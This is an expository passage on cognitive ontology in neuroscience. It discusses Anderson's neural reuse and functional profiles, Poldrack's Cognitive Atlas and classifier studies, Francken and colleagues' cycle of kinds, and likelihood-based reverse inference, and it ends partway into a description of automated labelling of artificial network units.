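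Different control tasks could also make a specialised region look versatile. Kaplan and Craver (2016), in *A registration problem for functional fingerprinting*, object that Anderson's method pools experiments with varied tasks, procedures and controls, and that this variety, along with imprecise concepts, might explain the apparent diversity. For example, one laboratory might compare naming pictures with looking at a blank screen, and another might use scrambled pictures instead of the blank screen. Visual activity remains in the first result but is mostly removed from the second, yet a database could classify both as language experiments.

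Even a low rate of such mismatches would matter because the survey averaged about 134 experiments per domain. If one in 20 had a control task that failed to match the visual demands, a purely visual region could be active in six or seven experiments in every domain. Anderson's statement that control tasks "(mostly)" solve the problem is therefore not enough to rule this out.

Anderson also expected older regions to have more uses, since they have been available for longer. Researchers don't agree on which regions are older, so he assumed that regions towards the back of the brain are older than those towards the front, and called this an oversimplification. In an earlier data set of 52 regions, those further back tended to be active in more tasks. The correlation between forward position and number of tasks was −0.41, so position accounts for about 17% of the variation. In the larger survey,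 the correlation between forward position and number of domains was −0.31, so position accounts for about 10%.

Anderson thought the direction of the correlation was striking, because the traditional view treats the visual areas at the back of the brain as the most specialised. But position is a poor measure of age. Many experiments show people something on a screen, so imperfect control tasks would add activity at the back of the brain regardless of its age. The pattern also disappears in Anderson and Pessoa's scores for how evenly each region's activity spreads over domains, which run from 0 (all in one domain) to 1 (perfectly even). Their eight occipital regions, at the back, average 0.73, and their 18 frontal regions average 0.76.

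Another prediction was that newer abilities should draw on more widely scattered regions, because more circuits were available for reuse when they evolved and the useful ones were unlikely to be neighbours. Anderson measured scatter in eight domains. From most to least scattered, they were language, reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. This order roughly fits the prediction if language is the newest of these abilities. However, only seven of the 28 pairs of domains differed significantly, and each of those pairs included language or attention. The "language" category also covers tasks ranging from hearing syllables to judging the meaning of sentences, and such a mixed category would look scattered whatever its age.

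The most distinctive evidence concerns combinations of regions. Suppose that language tasks and action tasks activate regions A, B, C and D equally often. In language tasks, A tends to be active with B, and C with D. In action tasks, A tends to be active with C, and B with D. A researcher who looked at one region at a time would find no difference between the domains, but one who looked at pairs would. Anderson analysed real data and found that the domains used overlapping regions, but each had its own pattern of co-activation. This shows only that experiments tended to find the regions active together, not that the regions exchanged signals.

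Evidence from brain damage seems to count against neural reuse. Some patients lose one specific ability and keep the rest, and pairs of patients sometimes show opposite losses. The psychologist Max Coltheart considered it a basic assumption of such research that each mental function has its own dedicated piece of tissue, and he thought the research's success supported this. Anderson replies that damage in one place can cause a specific deficit even in a system without dedicated parts, as David Plaut had demonstrated with artificial neural networks. He adds that such specific deficits are the exception after brain injury, and that even the most famous patients often have several problems. These patients' deficits are therefore compatible with reuse, though they aren't evidence for it.

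### Workings and uses

Anderson calls the tasks that a circuit supports its "uses" and the low-level operation that it performs its "working". Broca's area, for example, is active when people process language, prepare movements, recognise other people's actions and imagine human motion. In Anderson's 2010 theory, these are different uses, and the area may perform the same operation in all of them.

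Representing fingers and representing numbers may rely on the same basic operation, or "working", of a neural circuit. In a 2005 experiment cited in the *Précis of After Phrenology*, Rusconi, Walsh and Butterworth applied magnetic pulses to the left angular gyrus and disrupted people's awareness of their individual fingers as well as their processing of numbers. Anderson and his colleague Marcie Penner-Wilger have suggested that a circuit for representing fingers later took on numbers as well. The circuit might work like a row of switches that can be on or off independently, which could record which fingers have been touched or stand for a quantity.

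Evidence from magnetic stimulation avoids Kaplan and Craver's objection because it doesn't depend on subtracting the activity a scanner records during a control task. But a magnetic pulse affects a fairly large patch of cortex, so it may have disrupted two neighbouring circuits.

Anderson had a more general argument that the workings of local circuits are fixed. Long connections use energy, so if any small patch of cortex could do almost any job, new abilities could have saved energy by using neighbouring patches. He found that they used scattered patches instead, and inferred that local circuits have biases which suit them to some jobs and not others.

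Cherniak and colleagues found that the 57 areas of the cat's cortex are placed almost exactly where they would minimise the total length of their connections, which is one difficulty for neural reuse. Anderson thinks the finding is compatible with reuse, since connection length is only one constraint on the brain's layout. His argument still depends on how reliable the scatter measurements are.

A working is also hard to identify, because a list of the tasks that activate Broca's area, for example, doesn't reveal what operation the area performs. In *Cortex in context*, his response to commentaries on the original article, Anderson (2010) offered some specific examples. A year later, Anderson and Pessoa still thought their survey was compatible with one operation per region, but noted that many researchers would find it more natural to conclude that circuits perform different operations in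 different circumstances.

By 2014 Anderson had abandoned the search for one operation per region. In *After Phrenology* he compared neuroscientists who expect each region to have a fundamental computation with phrenologists such as Gall, and proposed measuring what regions tend to do. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and we can measure how readily it does so without knowing why. Similarly, a region is disposed to become active in certain kinds of task, and what it contributes depends partly on the other regions it is working with at the time.

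This change makes the theory easier to apply, because researchers can measure a region's disposition to become active but have to guess at a hidden operation. However, the theory now explains less. A chemist can explain why sugar dissolves by describing its molecules, and the finger circuit's row of switches would have been the same kind of explanation. A record of the tasks that activate a region doesn't explain why they activate it. Burnston at least lists what a region represents, such as motion or depth, whereas Anderson lists only kinds of task.

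### How to build a functional profile

Anderson calls his record of a region's tendencies a functional fingerprint. Other researchers use that phrase for something else, so "functional profile" is clearer. To build one, a researcher chooses a region and a list of task domains, then counts the experiments in each domain that activated the region. The researcher corrects for differences in the total number of experiments per domain and converts the results into shares that add up to 1.

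Take an invented database with four domains:

| Domain | Experiments | Active in the region | Rate | Share of profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.7 |
| Memory | 100 | 5 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Vision | 300 | 15 | 5% | 0.1 |
| Reasoning | 40 | 2 | 5% | 0.1 |

The region was active in 15 vision experiments and only two reasoning experiments, but the rates are equal, so the two domains have equal shares in the profile. If all four domains are equally likely beforehand, activity in this region raises the probability of a language task from 25% to 70%. The profile thus contains the information a researcher needs to make a reverse inference about every domain on the list.

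Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, used such profiles to measure how specialised each region is. Their measure of diversity is Shannon entropy, which is low when a distribution is concentrated and high when it is spread out, divided by the highest value it could have:

D = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares and k is the number of domains. In the invented example, the language share contributes 0.7 × 0.357, or 0.25, and each of the other three contributes 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.23. The total is 0.94, and dividing it by ln 4, or 1.39, gives 0.68. A region with four equal shares scores 1, and a region active in only one domain scores 0.

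This region's profile is 70% language, so its score of 0.68 may make it sound more versatile than it is. Anderson and Pessoa had earlier used a different score, based on how far the shares deviate from their average, which gives the same region 0.40. These scores are useful for comparing regions on one scale with one list of domains, but they have little meaning on their own. They also don't show which domains a region prefers, so a region with 70% vision and 10% for each other domain would score 0.68 too.

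Anderson and Pessoa found large differences between regions on their earlier scale. The top domain's share in the table below is derived from their figures for how much activity in the region raises the probability of that domain.

| Region | Experiments | Diversity | Share of top domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right transverse temporal cortex (early hearing areas) | 23 | 0.36 | 59% |
| Left amygdala | 25 | 0.42 | 60% |
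| Left inferior temporal cortex | 278 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Right fusiform gyrus | 174 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Right inferior parietal cortex | 192 | 0.89 | 15% |

The average for the large regions was 0.70. Even for each region's best-performing domain, activity raised the probability only from 9% to about 29% on average.

How diverse a region appears depends on how it is defined, because a diverse region may contain specialised parts. The fusiform gyrus is among the most diverse regions in the survey, yet it contains the fusiform face area, which many researchers regard as one of the most selective places in the brain. Similarly, scans of individual people later found patches in Broca's area that respond mainly to language beside others that respond to many demanding tasks.

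Anderson and Pessoa also divided the brain into 1,052 smaller regions, of which 595 were active in at least five experiments. The average diversity of these 595 was lower, at 0.52. Only two scored zero. Both were in strips of cortex that deal with movement and touch, and both were active only when people performed actions. The highest score was 0.79, for a small part of Broca's area that was active in 15 tasks from eight domains.

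The small regions had activity from only about 11 experiments each, and so few experiments rarely spread evenly across the eleven domains. A region with no preference, active in 11 experiments drawn at random with each domain equally likely, would therefore score about 0.7 on average rather than 1. At 0.52, the small regions seem to be more specialised than chance would make them, though far from dedicated to one domain. Scores also rise with the number of experiments (a correlation of about 0.5), and Anderson and Pessoa say they don't know whether more data would raise diversity across the whole brain.

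Another problem is that a region with little data may show no activity in a domain only because nobody has tested that domain enough. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by mixing each region's shares with those of the whole brain, giving the whole brain's shares more weight when the region had less data. Snyder and Troiani (2020) describe the method in *Behavioural profiling of autism connectivity abnormalities*.

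This is a sensible way to avoid false zeros, but it makes poorly studied regions look more diverse. Suppose a region's only recorded activity is in one of four domains, and the whole brain's activity is split equally among the four. Giving the region's profile and the whole brain's profile equal weight raises the region's diversity from 0 to 0.77, with no new observations.

Snyder and Troiani used functional profiles to interpret brain differences in autism. An earlier comparison of 299 autistic people with 376 others had found areas whose activity was unusually strongly or weakly synchronised with the rest of the brain. For each area, Snyder and Troiani used experiments on healthy people to calculate a profile over 30 domains, then tested which domains had larger shares than in the brain as a whole. These were memory, attention, reasoning, social tasks, action execution and speech in the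 strongly synchronised areas, and vision, action execution and speech in the weakly synchronised ones.

The authors hoped to explain autistic behaviour by relating it to these profiles. But inferring a difference in social behaviour from a difference in a region is still a reverse inference, and several other domains also had large shares. One frontal area appeared to favour memory, but memory was the only domain for which the analysis had found any activity there.

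Profiles can also describe networks of regions. Anderson and colleagues measured whether the members of a network have similar profiles, a property they call assortativity. Some networks were strongly assortative, and others had quite heterogeneous members. This matters for Klein's proposal to use the active network as the context that fixes a region's function, because we can infer little about any one member of a heterogeneous network from what the whole network tends to do.

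A region with a highly diverse functional profile may combine several inputs for one purpose or do several separate jobs, and its profile could be the same in either case. The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, responds to pain, taste, sounds and signals from the internal organs, among other things. Some theorists regard parts of it as zones where these kinds of information come together, while most experiments have looked for subregions with a specialised role. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* reports both shared and specialised representations in the insula.

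### Old categories and new factors

Functional profiles are an odd foundation for a new cognitive ontology because researchers build them from the categories of the old one. Anderson's surveys use familiar domains such as language, attention and memory, and Anderson and Pessoa took their domains from an existing database's classification. If "attention" lumps together unrelated processes, so does the attention component of every region's profile.

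The diversity score also depends on how finely the researcher divides the list of domains. Suppose a region's shares are 0.4 for long-term memory, 0.4 for working memory, and 0.1 each for vision and hearing. The entropy formula gives a diversity of 0.86. If the researcher treats the two kinds of memory as one domain, the shares become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the diversity falls to 0.58, although nothing about the brain has changed. Published lists differ in this way. Anderson's 2010 list had a single memory domain, and the 2011 list had two. Snyder and Troiani's list of 30 treats fear, anger, disgust and sadness as separate domains.

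Anderson proposes starting with task domains and then looking for better dimensions, which he calls neuroscientifically relevant psychological factors. The general method resembles the way psychologists arrived at personality traits. They gave people hundreds of questions, found that the answers varied together, and summarised each person with scores on a few traits. For the brain, the researcher would start with a table of how strongly each region responds in each task. A statistical procedure would then look for a smaller set of factors from which it could approximately rebuild the table. Each region and each task would have a score on every factor. Gold, Havasi, Anderson and Arnold had compared several such procedures on imaging results in 2011.

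A region's scores would form a profile over new dimensions, and it could score highly on several of them. Price and Friston hoped for one label per region, but Anderson expects most regions to need many entries from the list of cognitive functions, even after researchers have revised it.

Kaplan and Craver's objection applies here as well, because a factor may reflect laboratory practice rather than brain function. If language experiments usually have a resting baseline and attention experiments usually have a closely matched control task, the procedure may find a factor that separates the two kinds of control. A researcher would also have to name each factor, and the obvious way is to look for what the highest-scoring tasks share, which is how earlier researchers arrived at labels such as "visual word form area".

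In the *Précis of After Phrenology*, Anderson also calls for the new vocabulary to be oriented towards action. The size–weight illusion illustrates the idea. When people lift two objects of equal weight, the larger one feels lighter, which looks like a mistake about weight. Zhu and Bingham, whose 2011 paper Anderson cites, found that people judge heaviness in the same way that they choose the best objects for throwing a long distance. Perhaps people perceive how well they could throw the object, and psychologists found an error because they had assumed that the relevant category was weight.

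This is an appealing example of how a category could be wrong, but Zhu and Bingham found it by studying behaviour, without profiling brain regions. The factors a statistical procedure extracts from imaging data need not be categories of action. If most experiments have people lie still and press buttons, categories such as "throwable" are unlikely to emerge.

In reply to commentators on the book, Anderson said that reforming psychology's categories will bring great insights but won't give each region a single function. He expects to find irreducible diversity at several spatial scales. Existing surveys can't settle this, because they measure diversity with the categories he wants to replace and pool experiments with different controls. A better test would have the same people do many different tasks in the scanner with one shared baseline. Researchers could then derive new categories from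 some of the tasks and see whether regions remain diverse on the rest.

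## Rebuilding mental categories from brain data

In 2010 Poldrack asked readers to imagine that brain scanners had existed in the nineteenth century, when psychologists divided the mind into faculties much like Gall's. Researchers would have run a task contrast for each faculty. Because almost any two tasks produce different activity somewhere in the brain, they would have found active regions for most of the faculties, and Gall's list would have seemed correct.

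Modern researchers have come close to doing this by accident. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018) has a table pairing Gall's faculties with recent imaging experiments. His "impulse to propagation" is paired with an experiment in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, responded more to a romantic partner than to other people. His "ambition and vanity" is paired with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex when people judge themselves rather than others. The study's own scans did not support the idea that head shape reveals character, but the paper describes Gall's faculties as less different from current categories than they first seem.

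If brain imaging would have confirmed Gall's list of mental faculties, then finding a region for each item on a modern list is weak evidence that the modern list is right. Poldrack and his colleagues therefore wanted psychologists to state their categories explicitly, test whether those categories can be distinguished by brain activity, and eventually use the data to find better ones.

### The Cognitive Atlas

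The Cognitive Atlas, an online database that Poldrack and colleagues described in 2011, lists mental concepts and tasks. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) reports that it contains more than 800 concepts and 700 tasks. The database keeps concepts and tasks separate because researchers can't observe a mental process directly, only how people perform on a task that is supposed to measure it.

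One of the concepts is the phonological loop, which in Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory holds the sounds of words for a short time. In the Sternberg task, people memorise a few words or digits and then decide whether a test item was among them. The Atlas links concepts to contrasts within tasks rather than to whole tasks, so it links the phonological loop to the contrast between items that sound alike and items that don't. Another contrast in the same task, between test items that were on the list and those that weren't, might measure something about decisions instead.

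Poldrack and Yarkoni expect a database like this to settle some disputes by showing that they are only about words. They quote four published definitions of working memory, which variously call it a system, a process and a capability. Two researchers who disagree about what belongs to working memory could each enter the tasks they think measure it, and might find that they differ only in how broadly they use the term. Other disputes are about facts. Some psychologists think that stopping a habitual response requires active inhibition, and others think that the alternative response outcompetes it. According to Poldrack and Yarkoni, the two theories predict different patterns of similarity across many tasks, so a large enough set of well-described experiments could help decide between them.

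### Testing the parts of cognitive control

The Atlas records what psychologists believe, and Gall's followers could have compiled a similar record of their own beliefs, so it doesn't test whether the categories are correct. Lenartowicz, Poldrack and two colleagues had tried to test such categories in 2010, using cognitive control, roughly the ability to act on one's goals rather than on habit. An earlier search of article abstracts had found four terms that often occur with "cognitive control" and might name its components: working memory, response selection (choosing among possible actions), response inhibition (holding an action back) and task switching (changing from one set of rules to another).

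The researchers collected the patterns of brain activity reported in experiments under each label and trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. If the four terms name processes with different bases in the brain, the classifier should be able to identify the label from the pattern. Experiments on language served as a control. Language is thought to be quite different from cognitive control, so a classifier that couldn't separate the two would be no use for finer comparisons.

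Of the four labels, response selection stood out as distinguishable, while task switching separated poorly from the others. Lenartowicz and colleagues concluded that response selection probably names a real process and that poorly separated labels may name functions that exist only in the minds of cognitive scientists.

Figdor (2011) argues in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics* that the second half of this conclusion is unjustified. The classifier predicts which word experimenters used, so its failure may reflect how they use the word. If laboratories measure task switching in many different ways, the experiments will have little in common for a classifier to learn, even if the process is real. This was still possible in 2024, when Hazeltine reported in *What are we measuring when we measure task switch costs?* that procedures vary widely and that researchers don't agree on what counts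 as a task switch.

The pattern of the classifier's mistakes is more informative than its overall score. Suppose that half of the experiments labelled "task switching" mostly tax memory for the current rule, and the other half mostly require people to suppress the previous rule. The classifier would classify the first half as working memory and the second half as response inhibition, and would score zero on task switching. Researchers should then split the label, not conclude that nothing happens when people switch tasks. If the classifier had instead classified every task-switching experiment as response inhibition, its score would also be zero, but merging the two labels would be more reasonable.

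Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method, may also be too slow, because it measures changes in blood flow that add up over seconds, whereas most mental processes take a fraction of a second. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that if two processes use the same operations in a different order or combination, fMRI may be unable to distinguish them. Behavioral experiments also provide evidence about task switching. People usually respond more slowly just after a switch than when they repeat a task, and a theory of the mind has to explain this delay whether or not researchers keep the label "task switching".

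For these reasons, the 2010 result justifies some suspicion of the label "task switching", and of any study that treats different switching procedures as interchangeable, but not removing task switching from the list.

Poldrack's later position is more cautious than the 2010 conclusion. He and Yarkoni ask whether psychologists should abandon working memory if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to it. They say that a psychological model whose parts match biological ones is usually preferable, even if it is somewhat less simple. They imagine one model that explains 92% of the variation in some behaviour with one adjustable number, and another that explains 93% with eight. They would ordinarily choose the first, but would probably choose the second if each of its eight numbers corresponded to a well-understood biological variable. For working memory, however, there may be no replacement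 that both matches the brain and is simple enough to use. They know of no algorithm for deciding when a concept is no longer useful. The classifier offered no replacement for task switching either.

Klein's *Cognitive Ontology* (2024) describes a milder reading of the 2010 study, on which researchers should keep the categories that imaging can reliably tell apart. This is safer than deleting categories, but Poldrack's own thought experiment counts against it too. A classifier could probably tell experiments on looking at a romantic partner from experiments on judging oneself. That would separate Gall's "impulse to propagation" from his "ambition and vanity", but no one would take it as a reason to keep either category. A successful classifier shows that the two groups of tasks differ in the brain, but not that the groups' names describe the difference.

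### Categories derived from the data

A more radical approach is to derive the categories from the data, for instance by starting with brain activity. Smith and colleagues (2009), whose work Poldrack and Yarkoni describe, took the locations of activity in a large database of published experiments and extracted components, which are sets of places that tend to be active together. They looked up the kinds of task the database had assigned to the experiments only afterwards, and the components matched the existing task domains in plausible ways. Poldrack and Yarkoni did something similar with 9,721 activation maps from Neurosynth, a program that automatically collects words and brain coordinates from published articles. Most of their components were fairly selective for particular topics.

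The other way is to start with the literature, as Poldrack and colleagues did in 2012 when they applied topic modelling to the Neurosynth articles. This method treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with different probabilities, then infers the topics most likely to have produced the words in the articles. The researchers restricted the vocabulary to terms for mental functions (or, in a separate analysis, for brain disorders), then mapped where brain activity was associated with each topic. One topic, whose top terms were "narrative", "discourse", "comprehension", "memory" and "discourse processing", was associated with activity in the left hemisphere's language network. Another combined hearing and listening with attention, and was associated with activity in the auditory cortex on both sides.

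These topics only partly match the experts' categories. An expert list normally has separate entries for memory and language, whereas the first topic combines part of memory with the understanding of stories. This combination could reflect how the brain works, since following a story requires remembering how it began. It could also reflect how scientists write, because a topic model groups words that occur in the same articles. If those articles shared a mistaken set of mental categories, the model would reproduce it.

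Yeo and colleagues later used a more elaborate model of tasks and brain activity together, in which tasks draw on a smaller set of cognitive components and each component draws on several regions. This fits the idea of neural reuse better than a list of regions with one label each, and the components depend on activation patterns as well as on words. But the method ensures only that the components summarise the data well. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, cite this work when they warn that anyone who builds categories from scratch must show that the categories are cognitive and not purely mathematical.

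Poldrack and Yarkoni largely agree. They say that a model that divides the brain in the statistically best way will almost certainly not correspond neatly to psychological processes, and they reject both purely bottom-up and purely top-down programmes.

A category can also be useful for distinguishing a region from the rest of the brain but useless for finer distinctions. Chang and colleagues used Neurosynth to study the insula and found that nearly every kind of task activated the front of it, but its activity best predicted terms such as task switching and response inhibition. So "task switching" does carry some information about the brain, but much the same information as "response inhibition", which fits the classifier's difficulty in 2010.

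### Data that arrive already sorted

Several philosophers object that these projects, like Anderson's functional profiles, start from the categories they are meant to revise. Burnston argues in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* that databases label each experiment with the function the researchers believed they were studying, so if a label doesn't neatly match brain activity, the database offers no new category to replace it.

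Recent studies have sorted brain data into mental categories that were chosen beforehand. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes* kept 54,000 brain maps from an online archive and labelled them by searching their descriptions for terms from the Cognitive Atlas. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018) used almost 7,000 maps from 30 studies to train a program to recognise features from an existing expert vocabulary for tasks. *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization* (2025), a study of blood flow over the lifespan, compared its maps with those for 124 of Neurosynth's 1,334 terms. The 124 came from the Cognitive Atlas "to avoid selection bias". Using the Atlas stops researchers from picking terms that suit their argument, but it passes on whatever bias the Atlas contains. According to *Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive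 Functions Using Functional Connectivity* (2020), most of the relationships in such resources rest on psychologists' common sense rather than on data.

The objection is strong against the claim that brain data can choose mental categories unaided, but weaker against the claim that the data can help correct them, because a classifier's mistakes don't depend only on the labels people gave it. In 2009 Poldrack and colleagues trained a classifier on scans of people doing eight tasks and tested it on other people. It identified the task more than 80% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. In a later study with 26 task contrasts, a classifier was right more than half the time, against about 4% for guessing. Its errors were systematic, and it often confused similar tasks from different studies. This indicated that tasks the researchers had labelled as different had something in common.

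Burnston seems to go too far in saying that these projects offer no specific direction for revising the list. Confusions between two labels do suggest which labels to merge or examine. But they don't suggest what to call the result, and they can't reveal a category that spans tasks nobody has studied in a scanner.

Burnston proposes that researchers stop treating cognitive functions as things in the brain that explain behaviour. They would instead use terms such as "memory" and "attention" as heuristics for noticing differences between tasks that may affect how the brain processes them. On his view, how the brain processes information in a task explains a person's behaviour in it, and there needn't be any fact about whether the processing was "really" attention. He therefore thinks neuroscientists need a better classification of tasks more urgently than a better list of mental functions.

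Figdor had reached a similar view through a concern about vocabulary. Psychologists have no equivalent of the biologists' protein database, so a term like "response inhibition" gets a stable meaning only if laboratories use the same tasks to measure it. In her example, every experiment labelled "Stroop" might have people name both a colour word and the colour of its ink, and any variation would get a different but related name. She thinks task names are now about as inconsistent as a database that used "cat" for cats, mammals and Siamese cats, which would be useless.

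She also argues that a list of mental functions would be valuable even if no function had a brain region to itself. The Gene Ontology, biologists' shared vocabulary for what genes do, is useful although genes and traits don't match one to one. Her argument separates naming mental processes consistently from locating them, two tasks that Price and Friston had combined when they sought labels that fit single regions.

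Classifying tasks is not easy either. Figdor admits that researchers have no more principled way of deciding when two tasks are the same than they had in 1973, when the psychologist Allen Newell complained that his field was a collection of unconnected findings. They might count tasks as the same if they share cues or if they share pairings of stimulus and response, and neither choice is obviously right. Classifying tasks still has an advantage, because two laboratories can check whether they used the same cues but can't check in the same way whether their volunteers used the same mental process.

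### Three problems that depend on one another

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, explain why researchers cannot determine the right mental categories from tasks or brains alone. They describe three problems, each of which researchers can solve only by assuming answers to the other two.

The operationalization problem is to justify using a task as a measure of a capacity. The stop-signal task, for example, is a standard measure of response inhibition. A person presses a key whenever a face appears, unless a signal tells them to stop. The experimenter varies when the signal comes, counts the failures to stop, and from this estimates how long the person needs to cancel an action. In the Simon task, a stimulus may appear on the right of the screen while the correct button is on the left. People respond more slowly than when the sides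 match, supposedly because they start to prepare a response on the side of the stimulus and have to interrupt it.

Researchers commonly use both tasks to measure response inhibition, but they have no independent way to observe it and check that the tasks measure it. Francken and colleagues note that the Simon task might equally measure response selection or decision making. The study that supplied the labels for the 2010 classifier listed the Simon task under response selection. So the one category that the classifier picked out as distinct included a task that many researchers place in another category on the same list.

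An obvious way to check whether two tasks measure the same capacity is to see whether they engage the same brain mechanism. McDermott and colleagues, for instance, found that memorising a list of words and recalling a childhood experience activate partly different regions, although psychologists use both to study remembering. This test faces the abstraction problem, because whether two brain mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail we include in describing them, and no level of detail is uniquely correct. Similarly, a pendulum clock and a quartz watch are the same kind of mechanism if we say that each counts the beats of something that oscillates, but different kinds if we mention gears and circuits.

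The boundary problem is deciding what belongs to a mechanism and what is only a condition for it to work. Stopping an action requires a blood supply to the cortex, but no one would include the blood vessels in the mechanism of response inhibition. It is harder to say whether the mechanism includes the processes that keep a person alert for the stop signal. If it does, it will overlap with the mechanism for sustained attention, and a researcher may conclude that response inhibition and sustained attention are the same capacity.

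Researchers need some idea of which capacity they are explaining to decide how much detail matters and where a mechanism ends. They get that idea from tasks, which brings back the operationalization problem. Francken and colleagues call this loop the cycle of kinds and think it is a strong reason not to reform psychology starting from the brain.

Francken and colleagues don't think this circularity prevents progress, and they compare it with the history of measuring temperature. To check that a liquid expands evenly as it warms, scientists needed a reliable thermometer, which was what they were trying to build. They used rough instruments to improve their idea of temperature, then used the improved idea to build better instruments. Francken and colleagues expect psychology to progress in the same gradual way, with researchers judging a whole system of concepts together rather than one at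 a time.

This is a good argument against treating brain data as the final judge of psychological categories. It doesn't show that brain data should count for less than behaviour, since the tasks are part of the same circle. It is also compatible with much of Poldrack and Yarkoni's programme, because they too want to revise concepts and measurements alternately. They disagree with Francken and colleagues mostly about how much researchers can achieve with brain data alone.

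### Sorting the tasks first

*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes a procedure for addressing these problems and illustrates it with a hypothetical sorting of working memory tasks. The first step is to collect the tasks used to study working memory, such as repeating a string of digits, or the n-back task, in which people watch a sequence and respond when an item matches an earlier one. The second step is to group the tasks separately by several criteria, which might be their historical relationships, the similarity of the brain activity they produce, and how similar experts judge them to be. Each criterion may give a different grouping.

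The third step is to weigh the criteria by the purpose of the research and combine them into one grouping. A laboratory studying brain mechanisms might give the most weight to imaging data, and a clinic predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease might give more to medical data. Researchers then test the grouping in its intended use and name the groups only after that. In the example, "working memory" divides into "working memory maintenance" for tasks that only require holding information and "working memory manipulation" for tasks that require changing it.

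This approach answers part of the objection from Francken and colleagues, because researchers don't have to identify a brain mechanism before starting, and brain activity becomes one source of evidence among several. The resulting categories are broader than single tasks but narrower than "memory", and useful categories will probably be at that level.

But the circularity returns in the first step. If researchers collect tasks by searching for articles about working memory, they will miss any task that belongs with these but has always been classed as attention. The procedure can therefore split an old category more easily than it can combine parts of two. Starting with tasks from several neighbouring categories, as Lenartowicz and colleagues did, would fix this but take more work. The proposal also leaves the statistical method for the weighing, and the test of its success, to future research.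 Without a test, researchers could adjust the weights until they got the grouping they preferred.

Krickel and Goddu suggest classifying cognitive capacities by homology, or shared origin, a criterion that doesn't depend on a laboratory's purpose. Biologists largely classify body parts this way, rather than by function. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin are both used for swimming, but biologists group the flipper with the human arm and the bat's wing. On a recent theory, two such parts are the same trait if the same developmental mechanism produces them, however different they look when fully grown. Similarly, two capacities that psychologists now separate would be one if they shared a developmental mechanism, which would involve both the brain and the animal's interactions with its surroundings.

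This would be an alternative to sorting tasks by their names, and it would extend the project to nonhuman animals, which most of this research ignores. However, Krickel and Goddu offer only a proof of concept. The biologists' examples, such as the signalling centres that make a limb bud grow into a limb, come from decades of experiments on embryos, and research on response inhibition has produced nothing comparable yet.

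### Whether everyday words are at risk

Some of the terms on these lists, such as memory and attention, were in everyday use long before there were laboratories. If neuroscientists drop them, it might seem that everyone has been wrong about their own minds. The philosopher Paul Churchland argued in 1981 for eliminative materialism, the view that the everyday understanding of the mind is a failed theory that neuroscience will replace. Rebuilding the list of functions from brain data could look like a way of carrying out that replacement.

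In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst argues that people use everyday talk about the mind to interpret, predict and explain what whole persons do. Churchland and many of his opponents assumed instead that such talk is an attempt to describe how the brain works. If I say that my neighbour remembers where she left her keys, I am saying something about what she will do when she needs them. That can be true whether her brain has one memory system, several, or a set of circuits that also do other things. A neuroscientist's list of mental categories can therefore differ from the everyday one without either being wrong.

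This seems right for most everyday uses, and it removes one reason for resisting revision. It does not protect terms such as "response inhibition" and "task switching" when psychologists use them as names for hidden processes. Figdor points out that the ordinary meaning of such a technical term is only a hint about the process, and that experimenters must then define the term precisely through their tasks. "Memory" is used in both ways. Someone who says that a friend has a good memory can ignore brain data, but those data can count against a researcher's claim that a region performs memory retrieval.

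## Keeping the categories and improving the inference or the label

A region may fail to match a psychological category because a researcher inferred too much from its activity or labeled the region poorly, so the category itself could still be a good one. Correcting an inference or a label is also much easier than rebuilding a list of mental functions, since there is no agreed method for rebuilding one.

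### Comparing two named hypotheses

Machery's repair to the inference is to drop the priors and only compare two named hypotheses. For two functions F and G, Bayes' rule gives

P(F | A) / P(G | A) = [P(A | F) / P(A | G)] × [P(F) / P(G)]

P(A) has cancelled out, so the researcher no longer needs to know about every other task that activates the region. Dropping the priors, P(F) and P(G), leaves the likelihood ratio, P(A | F) / P(A | G). Activity is evidence for F over G if this ratio is greater than 1.

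Suppose the insula is active in 30% of experiments on affection, 60% of those on disgust and 10% of those on finger tapping. Then:

- Affection against disgust: 30% / 60% = 0.5, so activity favours disgust.
- Affection against finger tapping: 30% / 10% = 3, so activity favours affection.

Both conclusions are correct even though the insula is active in all three kinds of experiment, and neither requires a new name for what the insula does. Such conclusions are often all an experimenter needs. If two theories disagree about which of two processes a task involves, and a region responds more often to one process than the other, its activity helps to decide between them.

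Tokhadze (2022) argues in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* that measuring evidence by likelihoods alone can still guide comparative beliefs, despite the common criticism that it is too restrictive to guide belief. Comparative beliefs are enough for choosing between two theories, but not for concluding that people love their phones.

Another problem, raised in the philosophy of statistics blog post *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), is that anyone who keeps looking can easily find a rival hypothesis that fits the data better. Researchers who searched Neurosynth's 1,334 terms for a rival after seeing the activity would probably find one, so they have to name the rival in advance.

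Machery's method also takes the two hypotheses it compares from the existing list of categories. Like a classifier, it could therefore have distinguished two of Gall's faculties without showing that both were bad categories.

### Having a language model write the labels

Researchers who study artificial networks have mostly kept ordinary words too, and tried to get better at writing descriptions. Automated labelling usually works like this:

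1. Run the network on a large collection of text and keep the passages in which the unit is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what makes the unit respond.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict how active the unit will be on each word.
4. Compare the predictions with the unit's real activity. The score is often the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation.

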